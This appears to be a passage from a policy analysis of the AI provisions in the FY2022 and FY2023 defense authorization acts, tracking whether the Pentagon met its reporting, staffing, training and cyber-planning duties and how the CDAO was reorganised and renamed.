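The interoperability provision was still in the bill when the full committee reported it, according to the contents list on Bill Sponsor. It is unclear whether it became law. It is not among sections 211 to 222 of the final act, the part closest to its place in the House bill, but the negotiators could have moved it elsewhere rather than dropped it. Stanford HAI's list of the act's DOD-related AI provisions does not include it either, but that list is incomplete. It also omits section 916, which required the Secretary to demonstrate an AI-based dashboard for tracking DOD's management goals, according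 to GovWin IQ's *Select Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Requirements in the FY 2023 NDAA* (2023). Unless later entries in the explanatory statement show that the provision was enacted, it is safest to cite it as a proposal, House section 212.

### Priority projects and a plan for cyber operations

The two other main AI sections, 1513 and 1554, are in the act's title on cyberspace. The dates below are counted from December 23, 2022, when Biden signed the act.

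| Section | Responsible official | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1513 | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Set up priority projects for data, AI and digital tools, and assign responsibility for running and funding them | First briefing by June 21, 2023, then yearly until December 31, 2025 |
| 1554 | Commander of Cyber Command and the Chief Information Officer, jointly | Write a five-year plan for adopting AI in cyber operations | September 19, 2023; classified briefing within 30 days of completion |

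U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1513* (2022) makes the Deputy Secretary of Defense, to whom the CDAO reported, responsible for setting up the section's projects. Stanford HAI's summary instead names the Secretary.

The Deputy Secretary also had to hold the heads of the military departments, combatant commands and defense agencies accountable for several tasks. These leaders had to share data, recruit and keep people with AI skills, and protect AI systems from attack, including through "red team" exercises in which testers play the enemy. They also had to identify programs each year that should use AI.

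The act also gave other officials supporting tasks. The CDAO had to plan a faster way of approving software for use on DOD networks. The under secretary for personnel had to define career paths for civilian and military specialists in data and AI. The Deputy Secretary had to set a department-wide goal for adopting AI, with metrics and milestones.

The section's weakness is that it leaves so much to the component heads. They must share data, but only under plans that both they and the Deputy Secretary have approved. The shared analysis tools and cloud services they must use also need both approvals. They also choose which of their programs should use AI. A reluctant service could slow the work by withholding its approval, and the Deputy Secretary would then have to pressure it to agree. Congress did not specify the number of projects or a budget for them.

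U.S. Congress' *FY2023 NDAA, Section 1554* (2022) set more exact requirements for DOD's plan, which had to cover using AI to defend DOD networks and to conduct cyber operations against others. It also had to address attacks on DOD's AI systems and attacks by adversaries using AI. The plan had to list the AI already in use, identify missing skills, and give a schedule with costs and measures of adoption. The officials preparing it also had to work with the Defense Intelligence Agency on a five-year assessment of the threat from adversaries' AI.

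Greg Allen, a former head of strategy and policy at the JAIC, told DefenseScoop that Congress had heard for years that AI would matter for cybersecurity and now wanted DOD to explain how it would make that happen. But the section requires only a classified briefing, and DOD does not have to send Congress the plan itself. Outsiders would have little chance of checking whether DOD met the schedule.

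Allen also saw the act as proof that "Congress wants to see the CDAO succeed". The text partly supports this. Congress made the CDAO a required partner in several efforts but did not let the officer give orders to the services. For the cyber plan, the two authors had to coordinate with four officials, including the CDAO.

Neither section 1513 nor section 1554 was in CITI's mark or Smith's. (Section 1513 of Smith's mark is about a training course on information operations.) They must have entered through a later House amendment, the Senate's bill or the final negotiations. The explanatory statement's entries for the two sections should show which.

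Seymour thought the act emphasized using AI more than earlier acts, which had focused more on ethics, staffing and organization. This fits section 1554, but the shift was gradual. Sections 226 and 227 of the fiscal 2022 act already dealt with adoption, and a good deal of section 1513 still concerns staffing. Congress also authorized an extra $50 million for AI at Cyber Command and $75 million for DARPA to carry out certain NSCAI recommendations, according to DefenseScoop.

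### AI provisions from other committees

The same public law has many AI provisions that did not come from the Armed Services committees. The *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) has eleven divisions, and other committees wrote several of them, using the defense bill to get their proposals passed.

The Advancing American AI Act, in the homeland security division, sets rules for how civilian agencies buy and use AI. It exempts DOD from its requirement that agencies list their uses of AI. The intelligence division requires reports on how intelligence agencies are adopting AI. Some of those agencies, such as the National Security Agency, are part of DOD, so a few of these requirements apply to the department. The Coast Guard division includes a review of AI uses with the same title as section 226 of the fiscal 2022 act, but it covers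 the Coast Guard, which is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security.

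## Checking whether the Pentagon did what it was told

Most of the duties in the two acts end in a report or briefing to Congress, and the public seldom sees either. The lack of a public report is therefore weak evidence that DOD never wrote one, since DOD may have sent it to the defense committees without publishing it. Even a report delivered on time may not lead to any change.

Each possibility needs different evidence. Showing that DOD never sent a report takes a statement from someone in a position to know, such as an auditor, an official under questioning or a member of Congress complaining about a missed deadline. Testimony about an unpublished document is good evidence that it exists. The Congressional Record also lists many of the reports each chamber receives, under "executive communications", but not briefings. Budget documents and outside audits are the best places to look for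 results.

DOD itself has had trouble tracking its reporting requirements. In a fiscal 2022 review, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency headed by the Comptroller General, found that DOD officials tracked the requirements in separate systems. GAO also found that the office for legislative affairs did not always assign requirements to the right people and was slow to close those DOD had already met. DOD had begun reforms, but they did not address its lack of data on how well its reporting process worked.

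These verdicts are as of early December 2026:

| Duty | Public evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 226: AI goals and metrics | No known public copy of the report | Not publicly known |
| 227: easier access for AI companies to the Joint Common Foundation | None found | Not publicly known |
| 228: start executive education by December 2023 | Course for generals, admirals and senior civilians in June 2022 | Done |
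| 228: report to Congress by December 2024 | None found | Not publicly known |
| 228: mandatory training for all senior leaders | Voluntary in November 2023 | Not yet due |
| 232, as amended by 212: data repositories | A DOD data platform exists, but may not meet the requirement | Not publicly known |
| 247: responses to the NSCAI | No known public copy | Not publicly known |
| 909: chief digital recruiting officer | None found | Not publicly known |
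| 1531: digital infrastructure plan | None found | Not publicly known |
| 1513: priority AI projects | A 2023 strategy and new projects in 2026, neither clearly tied to the section | Not publicly known |
| 1554: AI plan for cyber operations | Testimony, a task force and a budget request | Done; date not public |
| 1554: assessment of adversaries' AI | None found | Not publicly known |

No duty is marked "not done" or "done late" because either label would require an admission or an audit finding about that section, and none has been found.

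### The cyber plan led to a budget request

The strongest evidence of compliance is for section 1554, which required Cyber Command and DOD's Chief Information Officer to write a five-year AI plan by September 19, 2023. General Timothy Haugh, then the head of Cyber Command, told CITI in 2024 that the plan identified technologies the command wanted to test and then give to its forces. DefenseScoop's *Cybercom establishes AI task force* reported his testimony and his announcement of a task force that grew out of the plan. The task force was to bring AI into operations, settle policy and technical standards, and counter threats from AI.

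The command then requested $5 million in its fiscal 2026 budget for a new project called Artificial Intelligence for Cyberspace Operations, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. The project would pay for 90-day trials of AI tools and for common data standards. The command placed the task force inside its Cyber National Mission Force as a result of the plan.

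Congress required a plan, which led to an organization and a line in the budget. The sum was less than half a percent of Cyber Command's $1.3 billion research request and a tenth of the extra $50 million that Congress had authorized for AI at the command in the fiscal 2023 act. The command moved the money from its operations budget.

DefenseScoop reports that the command wrote the plan "shortly" after the act but gives no date, so it is unclear whether the command met the September deadline. Haugh's testimony also does not show whether the plan included the costs and schedule that section 1554 required.

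### Senior leaders got a course, at first a voluntary one

DOD began training senior leaders well before section 228's deadline of December 27, 2023. *NPS, Partners Develop Executive Course on AI/ML Foundations for Senior Leaders* (Schehl, 2022) describes a course on AI and machine learning that about two dozen generals, admirals and senior civilians took from June 7 to 9, 2022. The Naval Postgraduate School developed the course with Stanford University and the Defense Innovation Unit, under the CDAO's direction. The course fits section 228, although DOD might have offered it anyway.

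Training every senior leader would mean running a course of that size many times, because DOD has hundreds of generals and admirals besides its senior civilians. In a November 2023 flyer, the CDAO (2023) told senior leaders that they "may apply to participate". Voluntary attendance was lawful then because the deadline for making the training mandatory, probably December 27, 2026, was three years away. An order requiring attendance, or figures on how many leaders have completed the training, would show whether DOD is ready for the deadline.

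### DOD could not count its AI workforce

The House committee's report language for fiscal 2022 led to the fullest audit of DOD's AI staffing. Langevin had requested a review of the technical and AI workforce in log 1453, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published that December, cites the House report as the reason for its work. GAO compared DOD's plans and strategies, reviewed the relevant laws and guidance, and interviewed officials.

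They found that DOD could not fully identify who was in its AI workforce or which jobs needed AI skills. The department had defined AI "work roles", sets of tasks that call for particular skills, and had identified some occupations that involve AI work, such as computer scientist. But it had not made anyone responsible for entering those roles in its personnel systems or for setting qualifications, and it had no timeline for either.

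Section 226 required the heads of the military departments to find gaps in AI skills and set hiring and training goals by June 25, 2022. A year and a half later, DOD still could not identify its AI workers. If the section 226 report reached Congress, its figures on skills must have been based on an incomplete count.

GAO made three recommendations, and DOD partially agreed with all of them:

| Recommendation | DOD's later reply | Status as of September 2025 |
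|---|---|---|
| Assign responsibility for identifying the AI workforce | Agreed in August 2024; expected to finish by the end of March 2027 | Open |
| Set a timeline for the work | Planned to code AI work roles by September 2026; said it needed more money | Open |
| Make the department's staffing plan consistent with its other strategies | Issued a new plan with pilot programs for hiring AI talent | Partly addressed |

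DOD had sent GAO nothing further by September 2025. The date for coding the work roles has since passed, and DOD has not publicly said whether it coded them in time.

### Strategies without a plan to carry them out

Public documents cover the same subjects as several of the other duties, but it is hard to tell whether DOD produced them to comply with the acts. For example, the fiscal 2023 act told the Deputy Secretary of Defense to set a department-wide goal for adopting AI, with metrics and milestones (section 1513). The CDAO published a new AI strategy in November 2023. GAO, which had recommended a more complete strategy in an earlier review, accepted the document and closed its recommendation as implemented.

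A year later, the department's inspector general (DoD OIG) reached the less favorable conclusion that the CDAO was overdue in writing both an implementation plan for the strategy and a policy on AI. Without them, other parts of the department did not clearly understand the CDAO's responsibilities, and there was confusion between the CDAO and the Chief Information Office. Both findings can be right, because GAO checked whether the strategy contained the necessary elements, while the inspector general looked for the plan and policy needed to carry it out.

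In 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define metrics for how fast a set of "pace-setting projects" put AI into use, and told it to report at least monthly, according to Air University, the Air Force's professional school. Sections 226 and 1513 had called for metrics years earlier. The order suggests that DOD's leaders did not want to use any metrics it already had. It does not prove that DOD had ignored the earlier requirements, because Hegseth may have been replacing existing metrics.

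The data repositories are also hard to judge. DOD's analysis platform, Advana, is now called the War Data Platform, and Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the department split it into three parts after it accumulated too many tools and purposes. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, said the office was concentrating on "modernizing the data layer". But section 232 requires repositories that suitable companies can use to develop AI, so a platform for DOD's own staff would not meet the requirement even if its data were good.

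### The CDAO loses its direct line to the top

Many of these duties fell to the CDAO, which has moved within the department since Congress wrote them. When the office opened in 2022, its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. On August 14, 2025, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), from the Congressional Research Service, calls this "an effective demotion".

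Feinberg argued that the move would connect AI research more closely with its use in the field. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the JAIC, said that moving an office away from the department's top leaders signals to the force that "This isn't a priority." Shanahan's objection has some weight because Section 1513 makes the Deputy Secretary responsible for getting the military services to share data and adopt AI, and the CDAO can no longer take a dispute with a service straight to the Deputy Secretary.

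Feinberg's memorandum said the move would preserve the office's "statutory responsibilities". DOD has also worked around reporting lines fixed in law when reorganizing. In 2021, a statute required the Chief Data Officer to report through the Chief Information Officer, so Hicks left that line in place and made the Chief Data Officer "operationally aligned" to the CDAO.

Congress could require the CDAO to report directly to the Secretary, as it did for the director of the Defense Innovation Unit in the fiscal 2024 act. That might not be enough, because in 2026 DOD placed the unit "operationally" under the same under secretary, according to the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*. As part of the overhaul, DOD also made Cameron Stanley, an Air Force veteran who had recently worked in the private sector, the new CDAO.

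### Three of ten responsible AI jobs filled

In October 2026, GAO published a review of DOD's efforts to make its AI safe and trustworthy, which the department calls "Responsible AI". The Senate committee requested the review in its report on the fiscal 2025 bill, and most of the work GAO examined came from DOD's own 2022 plan. The review does not test compliance with either act, but it shows how much staff and attention the CDAO had for one of its main jobs.

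DOD authorized ten positions for this work in 2023, including an AI ethicist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that it had filled three by February 2026. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a blog post about the GAO review, adds that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it reorganized under its new under secretary. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete.

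The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including work on a set of tools for generative AI. Officials from four parts of DOD told GAO that the council could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The Joint Staff, for instance, had difficulty coordinating its share of the 2022 plan.

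GAO also surveyed ten DOD organizations, including each of the armed services within the department, about one AI project each. Four said that no requirements for their project matched DOD's Responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). DOD had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so a survey of ten projects can't show how common these answers would be across the department. The evidence for the staffing figures and the council's lapse is firmer because it came from the officials responsible.

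GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that DOD give the council a charter stating its duties and how often it meets, and that it act on the staffing shortage. DOD agreed with both recommendations. GAO also suggested that Congress consider passing a law requiring DOD to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which were still open in May 2026 and which DOD is not legally bound to follow.

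### The Super Intelligence Office

On November 13, 2026, DOD renamed the CDAO's office the Super Intelligence Office. In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The department said existing programs, solicitations and partnerships would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Its announcement did not mention duties set by law.

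Those duties probably stay where they were. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) explains that the new terminology does not change existing AI regulations unless Congress acts. Stanley also still runs the office. The powers and duties inherited from the JAIC's director are the least likely to be affected, because section 212 does not tie them to a job title. Sections 1513 and 1554, however, name the CDAO. That should cause little trouble as long as the same person does the same job, but it would matter if DOD later divided the job among several people. A short memorandum listing the laws that now apply to the head of the Super Intelligence Office would remove the doubt.

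Outsiders now have more difficulty finding out who in the office is responsible for a duty under the 2022 or 2023 act. By late November the office's website named only Stanley and Mapes, the principal deputy, though earlier versions had listed other officials. Pentagon spokespersons would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for commanders.

### Which duties are still in force

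The two acts set end dates for several requirements: 2023 for the reports on the NSCAI's recommendations, 2025 for the digital recruiting officer and the briefings on priority AI projects, 2026 for the twice-yearly reports on the central AI office, and September 2026 for the board of advisors. A later act could have changed any of these dates. The main continuing requirements are the data repositories and the training of senior leaders.

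Congress has since passed more AI provisions. The fiscal 2026 act's title on cyberspace includes a subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A new provision does not normally cancel an older one on the same subject unless Congress says so. The surest way to check whether an older provision is still in force is to look in the U.S. Code, which prints many NDAA sections as notes and lists later amendments beneath them.

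In July 2026, the House and Senate had separate bills for fiscal 2027, H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) found that the Senate's version had many new reporting requirements and limited officials' travel until they met certain objectives. The travel limits suggest that senators no longer expect deadlines alone to get results.

### Are the reports worth the trouble?

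Congress required 500 reports from DOD in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures quoted in *Pentagon officials say AI use in the agency has increased by 1,775%*. Critics say that the reports take up staff time and that few people read them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now oversees the Super Intelligence Office, said in June 2026 that a yearly report to Congress would normally take 200 hours of staff time. He wanted AI to draft it in five hours, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026).

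If all 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, they would take 280,000 hours a year, or the work of about 135 full-time employees. This rough estimate, based on one official's example, is small for a department with hundreds of thousands of civilian staff. The burden is heavier when a small office has to write the report itself. An office with three people working on Responsible AI cannot easily spare one of them for five weeks.

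Unread reports are harder to count, because a committee can use a report in drafting the next bill without mentioning it in public. DOD's briefing on the optional data repositories was not yet due when the House committee drafted the change making them compulsory. The final act came three months after the due date, so the negotiators may have had the briefing.

The cyber plan and the workforce review are the best evidence that reporting requirements can work. Section 1554 required two named officials to make a plan for work they already controlled, and Haugh later had to answer questions about it before CITI. Auditors conducted the workforce review, published their findings, and kept checking on DOD's response. DOD was still slow to act, but Congress and the public could see what it had yet to do. By contrast, the reports on the NSCAI's recommendations covered a very large number of proposals,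 stopped after two years, and left no known public record against which anyone could check DOD's promises.

AI drafting weakens the complaint about staff time, but it could also make some reports less useful. A program that summarizes existing papers can produce a good account of what DOD has spent. But section 226 required officials to decide what they wanted from AI and how they would measure it, and section 247 required them to accept or reject the NSCAI's advice. A report drafted by AI would hide any failure to make those decisions.
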